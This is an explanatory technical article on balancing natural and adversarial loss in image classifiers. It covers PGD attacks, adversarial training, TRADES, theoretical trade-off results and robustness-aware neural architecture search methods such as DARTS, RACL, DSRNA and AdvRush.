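# Balancing natural loss and adversarial loss when choosing network architectures

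## What are natural loss, adversarial loss and architecture search?

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Natural loss measures its errors on ordinary pictures. Adversarial loss measures its errors on pictures that someone has slightly altered to fool it. Lowering one often raises the other, so researchers have built methods that aim to lower both. Some of these methods adjust the network's weights, the millions of numbers set during training. Others change its architecture, meaning which layers it has and how they connect. An algorithm can also choose the architecture, which is called architecture search.

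### The two losses

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 on the correct label means a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 means a loss of about 2.3. Write $\ell(\omega; x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\omega$ on an image $x$ with correct label $y$. The natural loss is the average of this number over the data:

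$$L_{nat}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(\omega; x, y)\big]$$

For the adversarial loss, an attacker may first add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and picks the one that hurts most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the definition that the field still uses:

$$L_{adv}(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\omega; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

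The condition under the maximum is the perturbation budget. It lets the attacker alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), the standard setting is $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories that most research on this subject uses. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker can shift each one by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, which people rarely notice.

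A perturbation of zero is always within the budget, so a network's adversarial loss can never be lower than its natural loss on the same data. The gap can be very large. Mądry and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on handwritten digits, and it classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. Under a simple attack with a budget of 0.3, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, its accuracy fell to 6.4%.

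Training uses losses because they vary smoothly as the weights change, whereas accuracy jumps when a prediction changes from right to wrong. Published comparisons mostly give accuracies. Natural accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with no attack. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) defines robust accuracy as the share that the network labels correctly both before and after a named attack. It matters which attack is used because nobody can compute the maximum in the formula exactly for a network of practical size, so every reported robust accuracy relies on an approximation.

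### One step of projected gradient descent

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget around the original image and repeats one small move:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + s \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(\omega; x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The sign of the gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ shows whether increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attack uses only this sign, moving each value by a fixed step $s$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is outside the budget back inside it.

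For example, if a colour value is 120, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the attack can move the value anywhere from 112 to 128. If the random start puts the value at 125 and the gradient is positive, the first step moves it to 127. If the gradient is still positive, the second step would give 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the gradient then turns negative because the other pixels have changed, the third step moves the value to 126. The attack updates all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at once in this way and recomputes the gradient after each step.

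An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of the full size $\epsilon$. It needs little compute, but it relies on the loss rising in a straight line up to the edge of the budget, which is often untrue. PGD follows the curve more closely. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Because the number of steps affects the result, papers include it in the name, as in PGD-7 or PGD-20.

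To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much worse perturbations. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still describes PGD as the standard reference attack for per-pixel budgets. But this evidence is empirical, and PGD may miss worse perturbations that exist. Because it can understate the adversarial loss but not overstate it, researchers now usually add AutoAttack, a stricter test that combines a fixed set of four attacks.

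### Adversarial training

Once an attack can estimate the inner maximum, training can try to bring it down. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell(\omega; x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD on every image against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. The attack therefore keeps adapting to the network. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, justifies treating the altered images as ordinary training data. It shows that a small step down the gradient at the worst perturbation also lowers the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in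 the experiments. The attack adds a lot of computation, since each update with PGD-7 needs seven gradient computations for the attack and one for the weights.

This recipe does not use the natural loss, because the network trains only on altered images. It also lowers natural accuracy. The network that kept 45.8% accuracy under PGD-20 had a natural accuracy of 87.3%, while the same design reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Adversarial training is still the dominant defence, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), and the leading entries on the public ranking RobustBench extend it with synthetic images or extra loss terms.

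The result also depends on which network one trains. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every image, though ordinary training of the same networks worked. Design matters as well as size. Guo, Yang and colleagues, in *When NAS Meets Robustness*, sampled 1,000 architectures from one family and gave each a short round of adversarial training. Robust accuracy averaged 50.3%, but many designs fell far below that, and those with more connections between layers tended to do better. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust NAS under adversarial training*, found that designs given identical adversarial training ranged from about 40% to 70% accuracy under FGSM at the smaller budget of 3/255. Differences that large are a good reason to consider robustness when choosing an architecture.

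### Architecture search and DARTS

Neural architecture search uses an algorithm to choose a network's architecture. In *HERCULES*, Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri (2026) divide any such method into a search space (the candidate designs), a search strategy (how the algorithm moves among them) and a way of estimating a candidate's quality without fully training it. Most search spaces are built from cells. A cell is a small block of layers that the final network repeats many times, so the algorithm only has to design the cell.

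The benchmark of Wu and colleagues uses a very small search space. Its cell has six connections, and each can carry one of five operations: two sizes of convolution (a filter that slides over the image), average pooling, a skip connection that passes its input on unchanged, or nothing. That makes $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, of which 6,466 are truly different. They trained all of them adversarially, on three datasets with three random seeds each, which took about 107,000 GPU hours. Training every design is infeasible in larger spaces, such as the one in DARTS (differentiable architecture search), which holds about $10^{18}$ designs. Before DARTS, good searches on CIFAR-10 took 2,000 GPU days with reinforcement learning or 3,150 with evolution.

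Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, brought this down to about four GPU days by turning a choice among separate options into a continuous one. Instead of picking one operation for a connection, DARTS runs all candidates in parallel and mixes their outputs. Each connection has one number $\alpha_o$ for each candidate operation $o$, and a softmax converts these numbers into mixing shares that add up to one:

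$$\bar{o}(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha_o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha_{o'})}\; o(x)$$

With three candidates and $\alpha$ values of 1, 0 and −1, the shares are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At the start all the $\alpha$ values are zero, so every operation gets an equal share. Since the shares change smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them as it adjusts weights.

A supernet is a network that contains every candidate architecture. DARTS mixes the candidates inside it, while other methods use it as a source of shared weights. Guo and colleagues, for example, trained one supernet adversarially, then randomly switched off operations to obtain individual architectures, which inherited the supernet's weights. This avoids training thousands of networks separately. It works to the extent that architectures rank the same with inherited weights as they do after separate training, which Guo and colleagues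 assumed was nearly true.

The search now has two sets of unknowns, the architecture parameters $\alpha$ and the network weights $\omega$, and it fits them on different data. DARTS trains the weights on one half of the CIFAR-10 training images and judges the architecture on the other half, the validation set:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ L_{val}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L_{train}(\omega, \alpha)$$

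This is a bi-level problem, meaning that one optimisation is nested inside another. Each candidate architecture is evaluated with the weights that suit it best, so changing $\alpha$ affects the loss both directly and through the weights. Fitting $\alpha$ and the weights $\omega$ to separate data also matters. When Liu and colleagues fitted them together on all the images, the best cell had a test error of 3.56% or 4.16%, depending on the procedure, compared with 3.29% for random search. They attribute this to $\alpha$ overfitting when it is fitted to the same data as the weights.

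Solving the inner problem exactly for every value of $\alpha$ would mean training a network to the end each time. DARTS alternates single steps instead. It improves $\alpha$ slightly on validation data, then $\omega$ slightly on training data, and so on. In the step for $\alpha$ it stands in for the ideal weights by looking one training step of size $\xi$ ahead:

$$\nabla_\alpha L_{val}\big(\omega - \xi \nabla_\omega L_{train}(\omega, \alpha),\ \alpha\big)$$

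A toy problem from Liu and colleagues, in which the weight $\omega$ and the architecture parameter $\alpha$ are single numbers, shows why the look-ahead helps. The training loss is $(\omega - \alpha)^2$ and the validation loss is $\alpha\omega - 2\alpha + 1$. The best weight for any $\alpha$ is $\omega = \alpha$, which makes the validation loss $(\alpha - 1)^2$, so the best choice is $\alpha = 1$, with a loss of 0. Without look-ahead ($\xi = 0$), the search treats $\omega$ as fixed while it adjusts $\alpha$, and it settles at $\alpha = \omega = 2$, where the validation loss is 1. With $\xi = 1/2$, the single step happens to land exactly on the best weight, and the search finds $\alpha = 1$. Look-ahead helped less on CIFAR-10, where it reduced test error from 3.00% to 2.76% but lengthened the search from 1.5 to 4 GPU days.

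The search ends with a mixture of operations, which DARTS trims by keeping only the two incoming operations with the largest shares at each node of the cell. It also discards the supernet's weights. The final network stacks 20 copies of the cell, compared with 8 during the search, and trains from scratch for 600 epochs (passes through the training data). The supernet therefore only stands in for the final network, and Liu and colleagues noted that the mixture and the trimmed design may behave differently. According to *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, a review by Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), many later variants try to fix this and related weaknesses, including a tendency to pick too many skip connections.

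The other main family is evolutionary search. It keeps a population of architectures, scores each one, discards the low-scoring ones, and makes new candidates by mutating or combining the survivors. It needs no gradient with respect to the architecture, so it can score candidates directly on accuracy, and on several criteria at once. It usually takes more compute because it has to evaluate many separate networks.

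### Pareto dominance and the Pareto front

With a single criterion, the best network is simply the one with the best score. With two criteria there may be no best network. One network dominates another, in the sense named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of networks that no other network dominates. Here are four invented examples:

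| Network | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 44% | Yes |
| B | 86% | 52% | Yes |
| C | 84% | 50% | No, B dominates it |
| D | 80% | 54% | Yes |

B is better than C on both measures, so there is no reason to use C if only these two numbers matter. Going from A to B loses 4 points of natural accuracy and gains 8 points of robust accuracy, while going from B to D loses 6 and gains 2. Choosing between A, B and D therefore also requires knowing how likely attacks are and how much an error matters. The front also depends on which networks someone has examined. A fifth network with 87% natural accuracy and 53% robust accuracy would push B off the front and leave A and D on it.

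### Where the balance can enter

A search of this kind works at two levels, choosing the architecture $\alpha$ and fitting the weights $\omega$. The natural and adversarial losses can be used together at either level or at both.

*NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026) presents an evolutionary method that balances natural and adversarial accuracy only when choosing the architecture. It trains every candidate on unaltered images, then selects candidates by a weighted harmonic mean of natural accuracy and accuracy under FGSM, which is low if either accuracy is low. It uses this weak attack because, without adversarial training, a stronger one would push nearly every candidate's accuracy towards zero, leaving too little difference between them for selection. After longer ordinary training, the best design reached 93% natural accuracy and 47% under FGSM. The FGSM result is weak evidence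 of robustness to stronger attacks, and the design needed adversarial training to reach about 40% under AutoAttack.

ARNAS, by Ou, Feng and Sun (2024), in *Towards Accurate and Robust Architectures via Neural Architecture Search*, also balances at the level of $\alpha$, but with DARTS-style gradients and with weights that train on adversarial loss alone:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ \big(L^{nat}_{val}(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha),\ L^{adv}_{val}(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L^{adv}_{train}(\omega, \alpha)$$

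The upper level now has two objectives, so it needs a rule for trading them off. The final 20-cell network then goes through 200 epochs of PGD-7 adversarial training, which again does not use natural loss. Other gradient-based searches replace the adversarial loss at the upper level with a proxy, such as a bound on how fast the network's output can change. In *Differentiable Search of Accurate and Robust Architectures*, Ou, Xie and colleagues (2022) argue against such proxies, saying that adversarial loss directly measures the network's errors under attack.

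The two losses can be balanced through the weights $\omega$ without any search, by training a fixed network on a loss with one term for unaltered images and one for perturbed images. TRADES is the best-known loss of this type. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Tiny Adversarial Multi-Objective Oneshot Neural Architecture Search*, balance the losses through both the weights and the architecture. They train a supernet of small networks with a TRADES loss, then use an evolutionary algorithm to select designs by natural error, adversarial error and number of parameters, and return the whole Pareto front. Training the chosen designs from scratch gave better networks than fine-tuning the weights inherited from the supernet. When the weights are trained from scratch, the search influences the final network only through its architecture, so the final training has to balance the two losses itself.

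## Why does lowering one loss tend to raise the other?

A classifier with only two input features is simple enough to work out by hand, and it already has the conflict.

### A linear classifier with two features

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant $b$, and predicts $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of the total. For features $x$, weights $w$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the cross-entropy loss is

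$$\ell_{nat} = \log\big(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b))\big)$$

The quantity $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss falls as it grows. An attacker who may shift each feature by up to $\epsilon$ does the most damage by pushing every feature the full distance against the sign of its weight. That takes $\epsilon|w_i|$ off the margin for each feature, and $\epsilon \|w\|_1$ in all, where $\|w\|_1$ (the L1 norm) is the sum of the weights' absolute values. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, could therefore write the adversarial loss exactly, with no need for PGD:

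$$\ell_{adv} = \log\big(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b) + \epsilon \|w\|_1)\big)$$

Take $w = x = (1, 0.1)$, $b = 0$, $y = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.2$. The margin is 1.01. The attacker removes $0.2 \times 1.1 = 0.22$ of it and leaves 0.79. Changing one weight at a time gives these losses:

| Weights | Natural loss | Adversarial loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.1), the start | 0.311 | 0.374 |
| (1.1, 0.1) | 0.285 | 0.350 |
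| (1, 0.2) | 0.308 | 0.377 |
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.371 |

Raising the first weight lowers both losses, but raising the second lowers the natural loss and raises the adversarial loss. The gradients at the start are $(-0.267, -0.027)$ for the natural loss and $(-0.250, +0.031)$ for the adversarial loss, so they have the same sign for the first weight and opposite signs for the second. The attack reduces the first feature from 1 to 0.8, which still points to the right class, but it changes the second from 0.1 to −0.1, which points to the wrong one. The two losses therefore conflict on features smaller than the perturbation.

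The conflict is also only partial. The two gradients are about 13 degrees apart, and a small step down either one lowers both losses. The difference matters more over a longer run, because adversarial training on this example drives the second weight to zero and keeps it there, while natural training keeps raising it. The conflict doesn't depend on misclassification either. An attacker would need a budget of about 0.92 to change this example's predicted class, so natural and adversarial accuracy are both perfect, but the losses still push the second weight in opposite directions.

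### Many weak features

One feature of size 0.1 hardly matters, but thousands of them can outweigh a strong one. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a data distribution in which they do. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

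The first feature is strong but matches the label only with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the other $d$ features is random noise with its mean shifted slightly, by $\eta$, towards the label. If there are 10,000 of them and $\eta$ is 0.03, each has the right sign about 51% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so it has the right sign about 99.9% of the time and is far more reliable than the first feature. Now suppose an attacker shifts each feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ towards the wrong label. The mean of the noisy features becomes −0.03, and their average has the right sign only about 0.1% of the time. The attacker would have to shift the first feature by at least 1 to make it misleading.

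Averaging is not to blame here, since Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces the same limit. If its natural error is $e$, its robust accuracy against a budget of $2\eta$ or more is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

With $p$ at 95% this is $19e$, so a classifier with 99% natural accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. If an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose first feature is right, the result looks exactly like an unaltered example of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. Such unaltered examples make up 5% of the data, so a classifier with 1% natural error gets at least 80% of them right, and must mislabel at least 80% of their attacked look-alikes. A classifier that uses only the first feature has the best possible robust accuracy, 95%, and its natural accuracy is also 95%. More data does not help, because the limit comes from the distribution.

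Photographs may not resemble this distribution, but Tsipras and colleagues found some likeness in handwritten digits. A linear classifier with ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, whereas a robust one ignored every pixel whose correlation was below a threshold. The same study found that adversarial training improves natural accuracy when training images are scarce, most clearly on digits, and reduces it once they are plentiful. That fits the linear example, since ignoring weak features helps when the sample is too small for them to be reliable but hurts when there is enough data to trust them.

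*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, states the trade-off as a theorem about some distributions, not all. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves that adversarial training with more hard examples, meaning those whose signal is smaller than $\epsilon$, raises natural accuracy and lowers robust accuracy on hard test examples. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the same as in the linear example.

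### Natural error and boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack because it was wrong already, or because it was right but the image lay within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary, the line where its prediction changes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, named the share of images in the latter group the boundary error, which gives an exact sum:

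$$R_{rob} = R_{nat} + R_{bdy}$$

Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and a boundary error of 41.5% under PGD-20. Most of the images it misclassifies under attack are ones it labels correctly when unaltered.

A trade-off arises when moving the decision boundary away from some images puts others on the wrong side. Robust error is the sum of natural and boundary error for any classifier, so the sum alone does not imply a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme case, in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates between strips of width $\epsilon$. A classifier that follows every strip has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into a neighbouring strip, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and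 no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

Zhang and colleagues turned the sum into the TRADES loss, with one term for each kind of error:

$$\min_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(\omega; x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} D\big(p_\omega(x),\ p_\omega(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here $p_\omega(x)$ is the network's list of probabilities for an image $x$, and $D$ measures how much two such lists differ, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The coefficient $\beta$, which Zhang and colleagues write as $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between the two losses. In the strip example, a $\beta$ near zero leads to the classifier that follows every strip, and a very large $\beta$ leads to the constant classifier. On CIFAR-10, raising $\beta$ lowers natural accuracy and raises robust accuracy.

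Unlike natural loss plus a multiple of adversarial loss, TRADES has a second term that doesn't use labels, so only the first term penalizes a wrong prediction that stays the same under attack. Images without labels can therefore help estimate the second term. In the attack, PGD now searches for the perturbation that changes the prediction most. It has to start from a little random noise, because at the original image the difference between the predictions is zero, and so is the gradient of that difference.

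For two classes, Zhang and colleagues proved that a loss of this form is an upper bound on the gap between a classifier's robust error and the lowest possible natural error. They also proved that no tighter bound holds for every distribution and classifier. The proof justifies TRADES as a training loss, but it does not show how much natural accuracy a network must give up on photographs.

### Do photographs force a trade-off?

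Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs with different labels are further apart than an attacker can move them. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single colour value. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the closest pair with different labels is 0.212 apart, or about 54 of the 255 levels, while the usual attack budget lets each value change by at most 8. The smallest gap was also at least three times the usual budget in three other image collections, after they excluded a few duplicates and very noisy images from two of them.

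If classes lie at least $2r$ apart, assigning each image to the nearest class gives a perfect classifier for any attack budget up to $r$. An attack that moves an image by $\epsilon$ leaves it within $\epsilon$ of its own class and at least $2r - \epsilon$ from every other, so the classification stays correct. This argument doesn't apply to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, because its Gaussian features are unbounded, which lets the classes overlap, and because its attack budget exceeds the gap between them.

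The proof that such a classifier exists relies on the full extent of each class, which nobody knows. Distance to the training images alone is a poor guide to the label of a new photograph. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation in a sample does not guarantee separation in the whole distribution. Tsipras and colleagues had already argued that even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, today's networks may get part of their accuracy from fragile features, and would lose that part if they stopped using them.

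There is also evidence that the usual budget can change what an image shows. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) took the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that their best network misclassified and asked three members of their own team, along with GPT-4, to label them. They judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. Even if people got all the other test images right, their accuracy would average about 90%. The study is small, but it weakens the inference from the 54-level gap, because an attacked image may look like a deer to a person even if its pixel values are not close to those of any deer image in the collection. When an image no longer fits its original label, no classifier can both keep that label and agree with people. This limits robust accuracy, but it does not show that natural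 accuracy must fall.

### More data and more flexible classifiers

Another explanation is the size of the training set. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that extra training examples can increase the error on new data even when every example is correct and a perfect predictor is available. In a small version of their example, the true output equals the first of two features. The initial training data reveal nothing about either feature, so a method that picks the smallest weights that fit sets both to zero. Adding one correct example, with features (1, 1) and output 1, changes the weights to (0.5, 0.5). The error on the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error on the second rises from 0 to 0.5. If the features have variances of 1 and 4, the average squared error on new data rises from 1 to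 1.25.

More data should then shrink the problem, and on CIFAR-10 Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by less as the labelled training set grows. They also found that robust self-training, which uses an ordinary classifier's predictions on extra unlabelled images to guide robust training, improved both natural and robust accuracy over plain adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 500 million mostly synthetic images and reached 93.7% natural accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are well above those of the early networks, so much of the original drop in natural accuracy came from a shortage of data.

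Some of the gap in natural accuracy between robust and ordinary models remains. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget have natural accuracies of 82% to 94%, against 99.4% for an ordinary reference model, and the penalty is still substantial against ordinary networks of matching architecture. The exception is CIFAR-10 with a budget on the total size of the change instead of the change to each value, where some robust models roughly match ordinary ones. More data alone may not close the gap. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that adversarial training loses natural accuracy on overlapping Gaussian classes even with unlimited data, apart from a special case.

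The tradeoff also depends on what a classifier can represent, and therefore on its architecture. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, recount Nakkiran's argument that robustness conflicts with simplicity. On one constructed problem, no linear classifier is both accurate and robust, but a more complex classifier can be. Morris, Murray and Stinson then allow any decision boundary. Under mild conditions on the data, the most robust boundary lies within a distance of order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the most accurate one, or of order $\epsilon$ if the most accurate boundary is smooth. In principle, then, a flexible enough classifier loses little accuracy when the budget $\epsilon$ is small. However, their version for finite data needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of input values, and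 a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. The theorem therefore predicts little about networks that people can actually train.

### Costs that come from the training method

Yang and colleagues attribute most of the remaining trade-off to training. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.8% of its training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, and under attack its training accuracy was about 50 points higher than its test accuracy. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly concludes that the hard part is learning robust classifiers that work on new images. Yang and colleagues also tried adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. With TRADES at $\beta = 3$, dropout raised natural accuracy from 85.6% to 86.4% and accuracy under PGD-10 from 46.6% to 49.0%. Because both rose, the network without dropout had not reached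 the limit of what was possible. But dropout closed only a small part of the gap to the 93.8% natural accuracy of ordinary training.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found direct evidence that some of the trade-off is avoidable. They picked out the training images nearest the decision boundary, where an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could still change the model's prediction. Weakening the perturbations on these images during training left robustness almost unchanged, and a suitable strength improved natural accuracy. Weakening them on all the other images badly damaged robustness.

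The reason is less settled. Most researchers had thought that networks learn these hard images too little, but Wang and Liu (2025) argue in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that networks learn them too much. In an adversarially trained network, attacks changed the outputs less on images where they succeeded than on images where they failed. Wang and Liu conclude that training shouldn't push harder for stable outputs, and that the boundary is in the wrong position. The result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that hard images start so near the boundary that a small change in the outputs is enough to flip them.

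Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, trace the trade-off to particular weights. In a pretrained image network, 5% of the weights received about two thirds of the adversarial gradient. Setting those weights to zero cut accuracy under the PGD-20 attack from 43.6% to 3.7%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.5%. They infer that adversarial training can update only these weights, which would preserve what the network learned from ordinary images. But zeroing them also cut natural accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so both kinds of accuracy depend on them.

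Yang and colleagues suggested changing the network's design, among other things. They noted that researchers had devised many new robust losses but kept using architectures tuned for natural accuracy, and they named neural architecture search as a way to find better architectures.

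## What happens when a search adds the two losses with a fixed weight?

To rank architectures by natural and adversarial loss together, a search has to turn two numbers into one. The commonest way is to add them, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks in advance:

$$\min_{\alpha}\ L^{nat}_{val}\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) + \lambda\, R\big(\omega^*(\alpha), \alpha\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \omega^*(\alpha) = \arg\min_{\omega} L^{nat}_{train}(\omega, \alpha)$$

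Here $R$ is a robustness term that should be lower for networks that resist attack better. With a weight of $\lambda = 0.01$, a fall of 1 in $R$ makes up for a rise of up to 0.01 in natural loss. $R$ could be the adversarial loss itself, but computing it with PGD would slow down every architecture step, so most searches of this type use a substitute that is faster to compute. Most also train the supernet's weights only on unaltered images, so $R$ affects only $\alpha$. The final network then usually goes through adversarial training.

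### Bounds on how far the output can move

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most that its output can change per unit of change in its input. If the loss has the constant $K$, an attack of size $\epsilon$ can raise it by at most $\epsilon K$, so

$$L_{adv} \le L_{nat} + \epsilon K$$

The right-hand side is already a weighted sum. *Adversarially Robust Neural Architectures* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2020) bases a search called RACL on this inequality.

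RACL bounds $K$ from the constants of the individual operations. Max pooling and skip connections have a constant of 1, and the "nothing" operation has 0. A convolution's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Power iteration estimates this norm with little compute by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the layer's weights until it lines up with the direction of greatest stretch. Each connection's constant is then the sum of its operations' constants, weighted by their architecture parameters.

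Suppose a connection gives a weight of 0.5 to a convolution with constant 3, 0.3 to a skip connection and 0.2 to nothing. Its bound is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.8$. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the convolution to the skip connection lowers the bound to 1.4. Cells run one after another, so their constants multiply. Over the eight cells of a supernet, a factor of 1.8 per cell gives about 110, and a factor of 1.4 gives about 15. Choosing "nothing" everywhere would reduce the bound to zero but make the network useless, so the objective has to keep the natural loss.

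RACL also draws the architecture parameters from log-normal distributions and adjusts each one's mean and spread. Products of log-normal variables are log-normal, and sums are approximately so, so the bound for the whole network has a known distribution. The search can then require the bound to stay below a target with 90% probability. This is a constraint, not a fixed weight. The search multiplies the amount of violation, $c$, by $\theta$ and adds the result to the loss. It then increases $\theta$ by $\rho c$ after each step, so $\theta$ keeps growing for as long as the network violates the constraint. However, RACL still uses a value of $\rho$ chosen in advance.

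*DSRNA* (Hosseini, Yang and Xie, 2020) tried two other bounds. One is a certificate, an attack size below which the network's prediction for an image provably cannot change. To compute it, the paper encloses each operation between two straight lines. A ReLU, for example, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so for an input $x$ between −1 and 1, its output lies between $0.5x$ and $0.5x + 0.5$. Chaining such lines through the supernet, with each operation's lines multiplied by its architecture parameter, gives a bound for the whole network that changes smoothly with $\alpha$. The search subtracts $\lambda$ times this bound from the loss, since a larger certificate is better. However, the gap between the lines grows from layer to layer, and the finished CIFAR-10 networks had an average certificate of about 0.005, roughly a sixth of the usual attack budget of 0.031.

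Their other bound uses the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input value. If an attacker can move each value by at most $\epsilon$, an output can move by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of its absolute slopes. This is the linear classifier's $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, applied to a network that is only roughly linear near each image. Random projections estimate the size of the slopes without computing all 30,720 of them. The certificate search took 4 GPU days, and the paper gives both 0.4 and 1.0 GPU days for the Jacobian search.

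Hosseini and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for both terms and did not compare other values. The terms have different units, so the same weight need not mean the same balance. The accuracies Hosseini and colleagues report, about 60% under PGD-20 and 97% on natural images, also call for care because they describe no adversarial training of the final networks. Dong and colleagues found that similar networks trained only on unaltered images kept less than 2% accuracy under PGD-10.

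### Curvature of the loss around an image

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) found that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved around each image. Penalising this curvature directly while training the weights made networks about as robust as adversarial training did. *AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) used a similar penalty to choose the architecture.

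To see why curvature matters, suppose that moving an image a distance $\delta$ in some direction raises the loss by $2\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}H\delta^2$, where $H$ is the curvature. At $\delta = 0.1$, the loss rises by 0.2 if $H$ is 0 and by 0.4 if $H$ is 40. For a CIFAR-10 image, the full curvature is a table of 3,072 by 3,072 second derivatives. AdvRush avoids computing it by comparing two gradients:

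$$R = \big\|\nabla_x \ell(x + hz) - \nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|$$

The direction $z$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and the step $h$ is 1.5. If the gradient barely changes between the two points, the loss is nearly linear between them and the term is small.

The curvature penalty is zero for any loss that rises in a straight line, however steep, so it covers only part of what an attacker can exploit. Mok and colleagues cite a theorem linking curvature to adversarial loss, but it assumes that the networks being compared have the same natural loss and that the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. They set $\lambda$ to 0.01 so that the penalty and the natural loss would be similar in size.

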